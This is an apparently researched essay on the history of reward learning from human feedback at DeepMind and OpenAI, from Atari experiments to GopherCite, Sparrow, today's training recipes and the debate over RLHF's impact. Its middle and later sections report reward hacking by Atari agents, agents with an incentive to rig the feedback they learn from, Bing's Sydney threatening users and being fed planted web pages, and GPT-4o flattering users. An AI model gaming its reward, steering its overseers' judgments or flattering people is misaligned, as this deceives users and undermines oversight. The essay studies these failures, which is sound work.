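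Anthropic built its own RLHF assistant. Its researchers published *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* in 2021 and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* in 2022. The 2021 paper proposed judging assistants by whether they are helpful, honest and harmless, and Ouyang and colleagues adopted that standard for InstructGPT. The 2021 paper's lead author, Amanda Askell, is also an author of the InstructGPT paper, for work she did before leaving OpenAI.

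Anthropic's early start is therefore weak evidence that other labs would have developed RLHF independently. One commenter on Christiano's post left Anthropic off his list of labs with their own version because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

### What did Leike bring to InstructGPT?

Leike was a primary author of the InstructGPT paper, which names him and Ryan Lowe as the two team leads. But the project began before he joined OpenAI. Christiano writes that after the 2020 paper the results seemed ready for production, and some of the team began applying them to OpenAI's products. Lowe eventually led that effort, which became a separate team. By the time Leike arrived, his new colleagues had already published work that started with supervised fine-tuning and used a reward model, PPO and a KL penalty.

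Leike then had about 14 months before the paper came out in March 2022, enough time to shape the project. InstructGPT's additions to the 2020 recipe included a much wider range of tasks, the ranking of up to nine answers and the mixing in of GPT-3's original training. Any of these could have been his idea, but the main text of the paper doesn't say who was responsible for what. Schulman told TalkRL that he wasn't a core contributor and had mostly helped with the reinforcement learning software and training details. No similar account from Leike has settled what his part was.

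His influence is clearest in the paper's purpose. The paper takes its definition of alignment from the agenda he led at DeepMind, and its discussion presents RLHF as a building block for supervising systems that people can't judge unaided. He still held that view in 2023, when he told 80,000 Hours that RLHF alone would not scale to such systems. Lowe's team might have built much the same product without that reasoning, since customers wanted a model that followed instructions regardless of the long-term plan.

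Leike therefore deserves credit for helping to lead InstructGPT and probably for much of the way it connected a commercial product to alignment research, but the basic recipe was in place before he joined OpenAI. He did this work as an OpenAI employee, so credit for it also goes to OpenAI. DeepMind can claim credit only for the ideas and experience he brought with him.

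## What did DeepMind build with reward models from 2018 to 2022?

DeepMind's researchers kept testing reward models in games and small simulated worlds until 2020, while OpenAI's safety team moved from games to language in 2018 and 2019. DeepMind published its two main language systems trained on human feedback, GopherCite and Sparrow, in 2022. Most of DeepMind's early experiments are about how learned rewards fail and how people might catch the failures.

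### Demonstrations and comparisons in Atari

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) followed up the 2017 paper by adding human demonstrations to the preference comparisons. It was still a joint project. Borja Ibarz, Leike, Tobias Pohlen and Legg worked at DeepMind, and Irving and Amodei at OpenAI. The first three authors were all from DeepMind, so by the usual convention of author order, DeepMind did most of the work this time.

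The team wanted to fix two weaknesses of comparisons. An agent that starts at random sees very little of a hard game, so its clips give people little to choose between. Comparisons also carry little information, only a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time. An expert game tester therefore played between three and nine episodes of each game, and training went as follows:

1. The agent learns to imitate the tester.
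2. The agent plays, and an annotator compares 500 pairs of clips. A reward model learns from the answers, using the Bradley-Terry formula as in 2017.
3. The agent trains on the demonstrations again, now with the reward model's scores attached.
4. The agent plays 100,000 steps against the current reward model. The annotator then compares new clips, the reward model trains on them, and the cycle repeats 500 times.

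In most runs, a program with access to the real score judged which clip was better, and hired people did so in the rest. In some runs, a program also added comparisons automatically by pairing clips of the agent's early play with clips of the tester's play and marking the tester's as better. The largest runs used 6,800 comparisons, about nine hours of work for one person, which covered less than 1 percent of what the agent did.

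Demonstrations mattered most in games that are hard to explore. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent made no progress with comparisons alone. In Qbert, it did better with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons than with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues report that about 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Private Eye was the clear exception, because comparisons made the agent perform much worse there unless the program added comparisons it generated automatically.

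The researchers call the agents superhuman in Pong and Enduro, but by a low standard. They compared the agents with the tester, who averaged −8 in Pong, where a negative score means losing, and whose Enduro play they considered relatively poor.

Hired people did worse than the program in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by letting the ball go past and making an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized deaths, which the game's score ignores, and the agent became passive.

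To study reward hacking, the team took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them and trained new agents against them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found loopholes, and the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed. The team saw only temporary drops in score when annotators kept comparing clips during training.

That is consistent with the endless Pong rallies of 2017 and is probably the paper's most useful result. But continued feedback corrects only the mistakes that annotators recognize. The agent that dropped the ball was doing what its annotators' feedback had trained it to do, so more of the same feedback would not have helped.

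### Instructions and imagined dangers

The Atari system needed a new reward model for every game. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) used one reward model for 990 instructions, such as putting a red circle above a blue square. The model was trained to judge whether an agent had carried out the instruction it was given. Dzmitry Bahdanau, from the Mila institute in Montreal, did the work as an intern at DeepMind, where his coauthors included Leike.

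The reward model in this experiment trained on instructions, each paired with a picture of a grid that satisfied it, rather than on people's comparisons of clips. It learned to distinguish these examples from the grids that the agent produced, and the agent earned a reward whenever the model's estimated probability of success was above one half.

This setup becomes less reliable as the agent improves, because it trains the reward model to treat the agent's successes as failures. To fix this, the team ranked the agent's grids by the reward model's score and threw out the top 75 percent, which left mostly clear failures.

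The agent then succeeded 99.5 percent of the time, close to the 99.9 percent achieved by the best agent trained on the true reward, and did just as well on instructions the team had held back. But it needed more than 100,000 examples, and with 8,000 it succeeded only about 60 percent of the time. On a harder task, building shapes out of blocks, the researchers wrote no reward function and judged 200 attempts by eye. The agent succeeded 92 percent of the time with four blocks on the grid, but only 24 percent when four more blocks of another color were in the way.

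The experiment also supports separating what the user wants from how to achieve it, as DeepMind's 2018 agenda recommended. When the researchers made red squares immovable, success on instructions about red squares fell from 98 to 52 percent. Further training against the old reward model, with no new examples, raised it to 69 percent.

The agenda had also proposed asking people about behavior that hasn't happened. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) turned this proposal into an algorithm called ReQueST. Siddharth Reddy was another intern, from the University of California, Berkeley, where two of his coauthors also worked. The other two were Legg and Leike.

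ReQueST first learns to predict how the environment responds to actions, then uses those predictions to generate short sequences of events. A user marks each step as good, unsafe or neutral. Some sequences are ones for which several reward models predict different rewards, and some are unlike anything the user has seen. Sequences with a very high predicted reward can reveal reward hacking before any agent does it. Those with a very low predicted reward provide examples of danger without exposing an agent to it.

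In the clearest test, an agent had to reach a goal without falling into a trap. The agent started far from the trap during training but close to it afterward. ReQueST's reward model recognized every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. The rival methods, one of which the team adapted from the 2017 paper, collected feedback only on places the agent had visited, so they learned nothing about the trap. Their agents failed 75 percent of the time.

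Reddy and colleagues designed that task so that the rival methods would tend to miss the trap. A program played the user in every experiment, and real people might find invented scenes hard to judge. The agent also gathered data for its predictions by acting at random, which could be dangerous outside a simulation.

### Agents that choose what to learn

If people keep giving an agent feedback and its behavior affects what they tell it, the agent may steer them toward a goal that is easy to achieve. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, worked out when this can happen. Stuart Armstrong worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and his coauthors Leike, Orseau and Legg worked at DeepMind.

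Their example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts whatever goal the parent names. Success as a banker is worth 10 points, and success as a doctor 1. A child who knows that Mother will say "banker" and Father will say "doctor" does best to ask Mother, even if asking her takes a point off the score whichever career is right, since 9 is more than 1.

If both parents would say "doctor", the child scores higher by not asking. Until the child asks, banking is worth 5 points, half its full value of 10. Asking would make becoming a doctor the goal, which is worth only 1 point. When the team trained an agent on a small grid with these rewards, it avoided both parents and went straight for the money.

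Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *unriggable* if the agent can't shift the goal it should expect to end up with. If R is the reward function it finally learns and h is everything that has happened so far, then:

E[R | h, π] is the same for every policy π

A learning process has the stronger property of being *uninfluenceable* if the right goal depends only on facts that the agent can discover but not control. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides which side a chess program plays, and its goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, the program can arrange for its goal to be that its own side loses. The goal is still equally likely to be a win for White or a win for Black, so the process is unriggable, but the program does better by switching because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

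One remedy is to define the goal by what people would have said if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still interfere with what they actually say, but it gains nothing by doing so. However, the team thinks a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

This complicates the Atari result, because continued changes to the reward model stopped the hacking there. The Atari agents probably avoided the problem because they could not plan for those changes. Each round of training treated the current reward model as fixed, so an agent had no incentive to influence the next one. A more capable agent that understood where its rewards came from might have such an incentive.

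### GopherCite

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues applied human feedback to Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model, in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (March 2022). The resulting model, GopherCite, answers a question and supports the answer with a quotation from a web page. All eleven authors, including Irving, worked at DeepMind.

The quotation makes the answer easier to judge, because a rater only has to read a sentence or two instead of researching the claim. Google Search supplied the pages, and the software could force quotations to match their source word for word.

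Raters first picked about 5,000 good answers that Gopher had produced when prompted with a few examples, and DeepMind trained Gopher to imitate them. Raters also compared 33,242 pairs of answers, which DeepMind used to train a reward model with 7 billion parameters. The reward model also predicted whether raters would find an answer plausible and supported by its quotation.

The GopherCite team used the reward model for reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty like the one in OpenAI's work, and to choose among many answers to the same question. The best versions gave plausible and supported answers to 80 percent of 115 short factual questions and 67 percent of 121 questions that needed an explanation. When GopherCite declined to answer the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest, the figures rose to about 90 and 80 percent.

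Choosing among answers made the biggest difference on the factual questions:

| Training | First answer | Best of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 50% | 80% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 61% | 75% |

With so few questions, the gap between 80 and 75 percent could be due to chance. On the explanations, reinforcement learning did give the best result, at 67 percent compared with 58. The experiment is good evidence for reward models, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning is the best way to use them.

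GopherCite did no better on TruthfulQA, a test designed to draw out false answers. A quotation can support a claim and still come from an unreliable page or from fiction.

Menick and colleagues modeled GopherCite's training on the 2017 paper and on OpenAI's language papers of 2019 and 2020. They were already developing GopherCite when OpenAI released WebGPT, which also learned from human preferences to answer questions with references to web pages.

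### Sparrow and its written rules

In September 2022, DeepMind announced Sparrow, which extended this work to conversation. Sparrow started from Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, all at DeepMind, trained it on two kinds of human judgment, as they describe in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). In one task, raters chose the best of several replies, and a preference model learned to predict their choices. The other task used written rules.

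Sparrow had 23 rules, including bans on threats, financial advice and claims to have feelings. The team showed each rater one rule and asked them to try to get Sparrow to break it, then report whether it had. The team used these reports to train a rule model, which estimated the chance that Sparrow had broken a given rule in a given conversation.

The rules were meant to counter a side effect of training on preferences. When the team trained on preferences alone, raters liked the replies much more, but the model broke more rules. Adding the rule model's scores to the reward reduced the violations, and so did including hostile conversations in the training data. The version that used both broke the fewest rules, and raters still much preferred it to the original model.

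Specific rules also made better use of raters' time. Raters agreed more when they judged specific rules than when they judged whether a reply was harmful in general (0.53 compared with 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement). A model that judged each rule separately also detected violations better than one that gave a single verdict on safety. Given a random violation and a random harmless conversation, it ranked the violation as worse 85 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the single-verdict model. It did better with half the training data than the other did with all of it.

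To answer a user, Sparrow drafts eight replies, four directly and four from search results, and sends the one with the highest score:

score = exp(p) / (exp(p) + exp(p̄)) × (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

Here p is the preference model's score for the reply, p̄ is its average score on test data, and r₁ to rₙ are the estimated chances that Sparrow has kept each of the n rules. Suppose a popular reply earns 0.9 for the first part and is certain to keep 22 of the 23 rules, but has only a 5 percent chance of keeping the other one. Its score is 0.9 × 0.05^(1/23), or about 0.79, which beats a reply that is certain to keep every rule but earns 0.78 for the first part. Averaging over so many rules means that one likely violation lowers the score only a little.

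When raters tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule, they succeeded only 8 percent of the time. The training brought no improvement on the rules about stereotypes, insults, subtle slights, or medical and legal advice. To protect raters from distressing material, the team had collected less data on these rules, and web searches often found convincing support for answers Sparrow shouldn't have given.

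When Sparrow gave evidence, its replies were plausible and supported by that evidence 78 percent of the time. Chinchilla with a written prompt reached 71 percent when it also chose among eight replies, so most of Sparrow's score came from the original model and the selection step. Supervised fine-tuning raised the score to 76 percent. Reinforcement learning added the last two points, a gain within the margin of error.

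Rules about single replies also don't cover patterns across many replies. On questions where the right answer was "I don't know", reinforcement learning raised a measure of stereotyped answers from 0.05 to 0.10, on a scale where 1 means every answer fits the stereotype. Much of the increase seems to have come from the model giving that "I don't know" answer less often.

### Why the language work came later

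DeepMind was two and a half years behind OpenAI when it published GopherCite, but the gap narrowed quickly after that.

| Step | OpenAI | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences used to train a large language model | September 2019 | March 2022 (GopherCite) |
| Answers with web sources | 2021 (WebGPT) | March 2022 (GopherCite) |
| Model for general requests or conversation | March 2022 (InstructGPT) | September 2022 (Sparrow) |
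| Public chatbot | November 2022 (ChatGPT) | None by the end of 2022 |

Part of the delay probably came from DeepMind's lack of a strong language model, which gave its reward modeling team little reason to move from Atari games to language. OpenAI had GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, while DeepMind first described Gopher in 2021. Leike also wanted to train agents that act in the world, and he moved to OpenAI just as DeepMind's language work was growing.

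Demis Hassabis's taste as a researcher may also have made DeepMind slow to bet on large language models. The DeepMind chief executive told the Swiss newspaper NZZ that the solution to language AI had disappointed him as a researcher. He found it inelegant to rely on the brute force of more data and computing power, though he accepted that this gave the best results and said DeepMind was building on it too (Fulterer, 2023, *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis*). But he was talking about the field after ChatGPT, not explaining DeepMind's earlier choices, so the remark is only a hint.

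### Why Sparrow was not a product

In VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*, Irving explained that DeepMind regarded Sparrow as a proof of concept that wasn't ready for release. Glaese and colleagues also thought their rules needed substantial expansion before real use. In its announcement, DeepMind (2022) admitted that Sparrow sometimes made up facts or went off topic. The paper and the announcement came out two months before ChatGPT, so they weren't written as excuses for falling behind it.

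Hassabis gave his explanations after ChatGPT came out, so readers should treat them with more caution. In Time's January 2023 profile, *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream*, he advised against "moving fast and breaking things" and urged competitors to be more careful. But he also told Time that Sparrow might go into a private beta that year, as The Independent reported. In the NZZ interview, he worried about unreliable answers, especially to medical questions, but admitted that the public's reaction to ChatGPT had surprised him.

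Errors alone can't explain the decision, since ChatGPT also made things up and OpenAI released it anyway. The Decoder noted that Google, too, mainly cited safety concerns for not turning its chatbots into products, but suspected there were other reasons. It also said DeepMind had mostly worked as a research institute. Most likely, DeepMind held back because it had a flawed prototype, no habit of launching consumer products and no idea how many people would want a chatbot. Its caution was probably sincere, but waiting also seemed to have little downside until ChatGPT's success made clear what DeepMind was missing.

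### Did Sparrow depend on Irving?

Irving had started the OpenAI team that first trained GPT-2 on human preferences, and he was later one of Sparrow's three supervisors at DeepMind. Sparrow might therefore look like a method that Irving helped develop at OpenAI and then brought to DeepMind.

The paper's list of contributions gives Irving a narrower role. He helped with the search system, the running and ethics of data collection, and the writing. Amelia Glaese, Nat McAleese and Maja Trebacz designed the overall system, and they and other colleagues built the two reward models and the reinforcement learning. Irving isn't listed as a contributor to either reward model or to the reinforcement learning. The team also used A2C, which came out of DeepMind's research, instead of OpenAI's PPO.

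There is less sign of continuity with DeepMind's earlier reward modeling team. Leike, Martic and Legg did not co-author the GopherCite or Sparrow papers. There is a weak connection through John Aslanides, one of Sparrow's four lead authors, who had written a paper on reinforcement learning with Leike in 2017, according to the index ML Anthology.

Irving's influence is easier to see in the project's purpose. Glaese and colleagues chose conversation partly to gain experience for a later goal of having AI systems help people judge other AI systems by discussing their work. Debate, which Irving had proposed at OpenAI, was one way to do this.

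Sparrow is therefore good evidence that by 2022 DeepMind could build a capable chatbot with its own language models, algorithms and engineers. But the method had been public for at least two years by then, and one of the people who had developed it was helping to run the project, so Sparrow is poor evidence that DeepMind would have worked out the method without OpenAI. His experience probably saved the team time, but they could probably have built something similar without him, since most of what they needed had been published.

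## How much do today's models owe to this work, and did it help safety?

DeepMind's share of credit matters more if today's models still depend on the 2017 method, and it becomes blame if the method did more harm than good. Technical reports from 2025 and 2026 show fairly well how developers now train models. It is harder to judge whether the method helped safety. The most detailed argument about that was in early 2023, between Christiano and a critic who thought RLHF had drawn a great deal of money into AI.

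### Alternatives to a reward learned from people

Each of the main alternatives drops or changes at least one of the 2017 system's three parts: human comparisons, a reward model and reinforcement learning.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Stanford researchers published in 2023, keeps the comparisons but needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies the original model's probability of an answer by exp(r/β). Solving that formula for r shows which reward a given policy would be best for. Apart from a constant that is the same for every answer to a prompt, that reward is:

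s(y) = β × ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

As before, π is the model in training and ρ is the original model. In the Bradley-Terry formula, s replaces the reward model's score, and the constant cancels out. Developers then adjust the language model itself until it predicts people's choices well. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made answer A 1,000 times as likely as before and answer B one-thousandth as likely. The scores are about 0.69 and −0.69, so the model predicts that a person will pick A 80 percent of the time. DPO is simpler than RLHF, but it learns from a fixed set of answers unless developers keep collecting new ones. The endless Pong rallies of 2017 came from that kind of fixed data.

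With AI feedback, a language model compares or scores outputs in place of people, often by following written principles. Developers can use its judgments directly as the reward, or they can train a reward model on its choices, which can keep all of the 2017 structure except the human judges.

A written rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, which a language model uses to grade each answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts the criteria into four categories: essential, important, optional and pitfall. For example, giving the right final answer might be essential, while being brief might be optional. Rubrics don't require comparisons between answers, and the grader doesn't have to learn from human choices.

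Verifiable rewards come from a program that checks the result. In an example from *Lecture 5* of Nathan Lambert's course on training language models, the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, and the program gives a reward of 1 if the answer is 77. No program can check an explanation of opportunity cost in the same way. Training with verifiable rewards uses neither comparisons nor a reward model, and returns to the hand-written reward functions that the method in the 2017 paper was meant to avoid.

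| Method | Judge | Separate reward model? | Reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2017 method | People compare outputs | Yes | Yes |
| DPO | People or a model compare outputs | No | No |
| AI feedback | A model compares or scores outputs | Sometimes | Usually |
| Written rubrics | A model checks a list of criteria | No | Yes |
| Verifiable rewards | A program checks the result | No | Yes |

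### What developers use now

Lambert and Finbarr Timbers, who had both trained open models at the nonprofit institute Ai2, reviewed the published recipes in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*. In 2024, Meta's Llama 3 used a reward model only to filter answers, then applied DPO, and repeated the process six times. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek centered its R1 model's training on verifiable rewards, and DPO then began to disappear from the leading recipes. By 2026 many developers were training separate specialists in fields such as math and coding and merging them into one model.

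Lambert judged that developers had moved on from almost every part of the InstructGPT recipe within four years. He guessed that they still used some human preference data but that synthetic data had a much bigger role. Developers also still used reward models, though no longer mainly as the target of reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek has moved especially far from the 2017 method. It uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes abandoning the usual reward model trained on extensive human labels. Instead, the model that writes the answers also grades them against rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it to do both. This approach uses only what the paper calls a minimal set of human judgments.

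Nvidia has kept much more of the method. It trained *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) on verifiable rewards in 21 kinds of task, then on software engineering, and finally in a separate RLHF stage. The reward model in that last stage learned from people's preferences, including newly collected ones, but it is "generative", meaning it writes out its reasoning before it decides. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes how the reward model reads a conversation and two possible answers, discusses the strengths and weaknesses of each, scores both for helpfulness and ranks them. It does this for every pair of answers the policy has written to the same prompt, so sixteen answers would require 120 comparisons, far more than anyone would pay people to make.

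*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) says Nvidia chose generative reward models partly because several studies had found that they handle unfamiliar answers better than Bradley-Terry models do, which reduces the risk of reward hacking. The system therefore no longer uses the 1952 Bradley-Terry formula, but it still trains a reward model on human comparisons and uses that model's judgments to train the policy.

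*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) allows a rough estimate of how much RLHF still contributes. Nvidia used RLHF as the main training for one specialist model, the "alignment teacher", which focuses on conversation. The final model then answered prompts from every specialty, and training moved its word choices toward those of the relevant teacher. The alignment teacher handled 20 percent of the prompts in the first stage and 30 percent in the second, or about 27 percent overall. This figure measures how Nvidia divided up the training, but the share of the model's quality that came from RLHF could be higher or lower.

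Other gains come from training that doesn't use human preferences. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports that further training on real software tasks raised the model's score on a programming test from 86.9 to 92.1 percent. The training didn't use a KL penalty, which is common in RLHF and keeps a model close to its starting version.

The companies behind the best-known chatbots publish less. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it trains ChatGPT with rewards from many sources, for answers that are correct, helpful and safe, that follow its written guidelines, and that users like. Anthropic aims its training at the values in a written constitution, but still has crowd workers choose between answers, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5. Neither company reveals how much weight it gives human choices.

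There is also some evidence that developers underrate the older method, RLHF. Timbers pointed out that Nemotron 3 Super gained a lot from its RLHF stage, even though such stages had gone out of fashion, and he suspected that some of the changes were due more to fashion than to careful experiments. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reasoning models trained on verifiable rewards still use large amounts of RLHF.

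Human comparisons have become a sizable business too. The 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game cost $36 in 2017. Lambert estimates in *Lecture 8* that a typical contract for human data now costs about $500,000, and buyers throw out much of the first batches. Arena, a company that has people compare models' answers, had annualized revenue of about $100 million in 2026, though its customers pay to test models.

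Today's models owe less to the 2017 method than ChatGPT did in 2022. Their skill at math and programming comes mostly from their larger size and from verifiable rewards. They owe the method more for qualities that nobody can write a test for, such as tone, helpfulness and the quality of an explanation, though AI judges are taking over much of the judging there too.

### Christiano's defense

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano answered the charge that this research had been harmful. He mainly argued that researchers can't work productively on harder alignment problems until someone has built the basic solution. Few people will be persuaded that RLHF will eventually fail if nobody has tried it. With a working system, researchers can check which of the predicted failures are real.

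He added that debate and recursive reward modeling build directly on RLHF. He thought much of the earlier alignment research was necessary only if learning from people took an impractical amount of feedback, so showing that a practical amount was enough helped researchers decide what to work on.

As for the downside, Christiano thought RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at the time, since imitating good answers worked nearly as well. In a footnote he added much later, he "wildly" guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period, and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days.

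In the comments he said the objection he found most compelling was that most of the follow-up methods didn't work well on models the size of GPT-3 and began to work only on later ones. That meant safety researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods better suited to small models. This is a serious problem for his defense, because having the basic method early is much less valuable if the next step has to wait for bigger models.

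### How much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Christiano's post appeared, disagreed strongly in the comments. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, by raising OpenAI's value and starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed most of that to RLHF, which he considered the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. After ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

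Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a great deal since GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT became popular because it was built for conversation, was easy to try, and reached a public that hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He wrote that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that people would have realized how good the models were by the time GPT-4 came out, if not before.

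His evidence came from two OpenAI models: text-davinci-002, trained by supervised learning, and text-davinci-003, trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model. The comparisons he had seen suggested a real but modest difference. Another commenter pointed out that the supervised model had apparently learned to imitate the outputs of OpenAI's own models that human reviewers had rated highest. It had therefore already learned from human judgments, so the comparison shows only what the reward model and reinforcement learning added. The models may also have differed in other ways.

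The InstructGPT result is better evidence, because it compares models that started from the same GPT-3. Labelers preferred the full method to imitation alone about 73 percent of the time. That is a substantial gain, but ChatGPT probably would not have failed without it.

Habryka also argued that good training dialogues would have been much harder to produce, and that RLHF gives developers finer control, such as over whether a chatbot makes controversial remarks. Christiano thought written examples gave finer control but produced a worse model. DeepMind's experience with Sparrow partly supports Habryka, since a reward for keeping the rules offset the harm done by training on preferences alone. A reward can reduce a particular kind of bad answer, but only if developers design it to discourage that kind of answer.

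Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the investment than it first seemed. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at between $200 billion and $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano said he was probably happy to agree with that. Christiano estimated that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly toward AGI and was worried about a race.

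Both figures cover the whole of ChatGPT. Habryka attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF, or at least 4 to 8 weeks by his numbers. Christiano thought RLHF's share was less than half, and half of his range would be a few days to two weeks. These are guesses by two well-informed people, and nobody has a good way to check them. But even the higher guess is a matter of months, and much of the disagreement is about whether a few weeks of delay would have been worth more than an early start on safety research.

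Christiano conceded more to Patel later that year, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. He said the publicity around ChatGPT was probably harmful on balance, but much less harmful than speeding up AI in general, because it also got governments to start preparing. He accepted that alignment makes AI more usable for everyone, including authoritarian governments. He still thought alignment research was worth doing, because it would significantly reduce the risk of an AI takeover before it sped up AI by as much as a year.

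### The dispute over Sydney

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. Early users, who knew it by the code name Sydney, published conversations in which it was hostile and threatening. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it on chat transcripts without RLHF. Habryka thought this was a natural experiment. He wrote that, if the guess was right, using RLHF instead of supervised training made the difference between a viable product and an unviable one.

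One commenter blamed Microsoft's training data, pointing out that Sydney often repeated itself while text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither had been through RLHF. Habryka found this explanation plausible but doubted it, and offered to bet that if Microsoft relied on more supervised training, Sydney would keep failing in much worse ways than ChatGPT. Sydney could also search the web, and some users were deliberately planting pages for it to find, a kind of attack that ChatGPT didn't face at the time.

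Sydney is therefore weak evidence about RLHF. It was a single product, the account of its training was a guess, and web search alone might explain some of the trouble. One commenter in the exchange made the useful suggestion that RLHF might do little to improve a model's good answers but much more to prevent terrible ones. A company deciding whether to launch a chatbot worries most about the terrible ones, and tests on ordinary questions, like the ones Christiano relied on, would mostly miss that benefit.

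### When users liked the wrong thing

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because it had become sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update did well in automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy, and managers approved the launch based on the positive results. The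 update reached all users on April 25. By April 27 OpenAI saw that something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the old version.

This is reward hacking again, this time with the public as judges. Like the Atari agent that let the ball drop, the model did what its judges had rewarded, and more ratings of the same kind would probably have made things worse. The 2017 method is only partly to blame, because a thumbs-up is a cruder signal than the comparisons that method used, and it comes from the person being flattered, who may know nothing about the alternatives.

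Christiano had discussed a general form of this worry two years earlier. Critics argued that RLHF hides problems, since it trains models to avoid behavior that looks bad and leaves behavior that only looks good. He answered that RLHF also produces realistic examples of models misleading the people who judge them, which researchers need to study the problem. He thought that without RLHF, developers would cover up bad behavior with cruder fixes.

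The GPT-4o episode supports him up to a point. Once OpenAI saw the problem, it restored the old version in about a day. It also added tests for sycophancy and decided that such behavior could block a launch. Other companies work on it too. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than the previous Sonnet, though slightly more often discouraging or moralizing.

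But OpenAI noticed because the flattery was so obvious. The update had passed user testing, and a subtler version might have stayed in place for months. Fixing visible failures is not much evidence that developers can catch the failures people approve of.

Replacing human judges doesn't remove the difficulty either. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a model trained on a rubric learns to satisfy the grader, which can make mistakes. The rubric can also leave out something important, and it may become easier to exploit as the model adapts to it. Christiano and colleagues saw much the same problem in Pong, which is a reason to think the early research on learned rewards will stay useful even if human comparisons disappear.

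### What a lab takes on when it claims credit

If Christiano is right, RLHF did a modest amount of good and very little harm. Most of the good came from the research it made possible, so a lab's credit depends on what it did next. On this view, DeepMind deserves credit for its 2018 agenda and its experiments on reward hacking, and OpenAI for its work on critiques. OpenAI would also bear most of the responsibility for the rush of investment, because it alone decided to release ChatGPT.

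On Habryka's view, anyone who gets credit for RLHF also shares responsibility for billions of dollars and several weeks of lost time. A small share of the credit would then reflect better on DeepMind than a large one. OpenAI would look worse than DeepMind, because it both developed the method for language models and sold the result.

Whichever view is right, DeepMind can't claim full credit for the safety research that followed while dismissing the race to build chatbots as inevitable. Habryka complained that people who defended RLHF research used to argue that it probably wouldn't happen without them, which made their work sound valuable. After ChatGPT took off, Christiano defended the work partly by arguing that others would have developed RLHF anyway. If others would soon have done so, the work only made both the safety benefits and the commercial harms arrive a little earlier.

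## Would OpenAI alone have produced the same results?

OpenAI would probably have produced much the same results without DeepMind's researchers. The 2017 paper might have come out a few months later, and the language models hardly later at all. But the answer depends on how much of DeepMind we imagine removing. We could remove only its three researchers' work on the 2017 project, its entire safety team, or the company itself. If DeepMind had never been founded, the Atari research behind the 2017 paper would not have existed either, nor would one of the reasons for founding OpenAI.

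### If DeepMind's researchers had stayed out

DeepMind's announcement (2017) listed Leike, Martic and Legg as its members of an ongoing collaboration with OpenAI. Without them, OpenAI would still have had Christiano, Amodei and Brown, as well as DeepMind's published work on Atari, which anyone could use.

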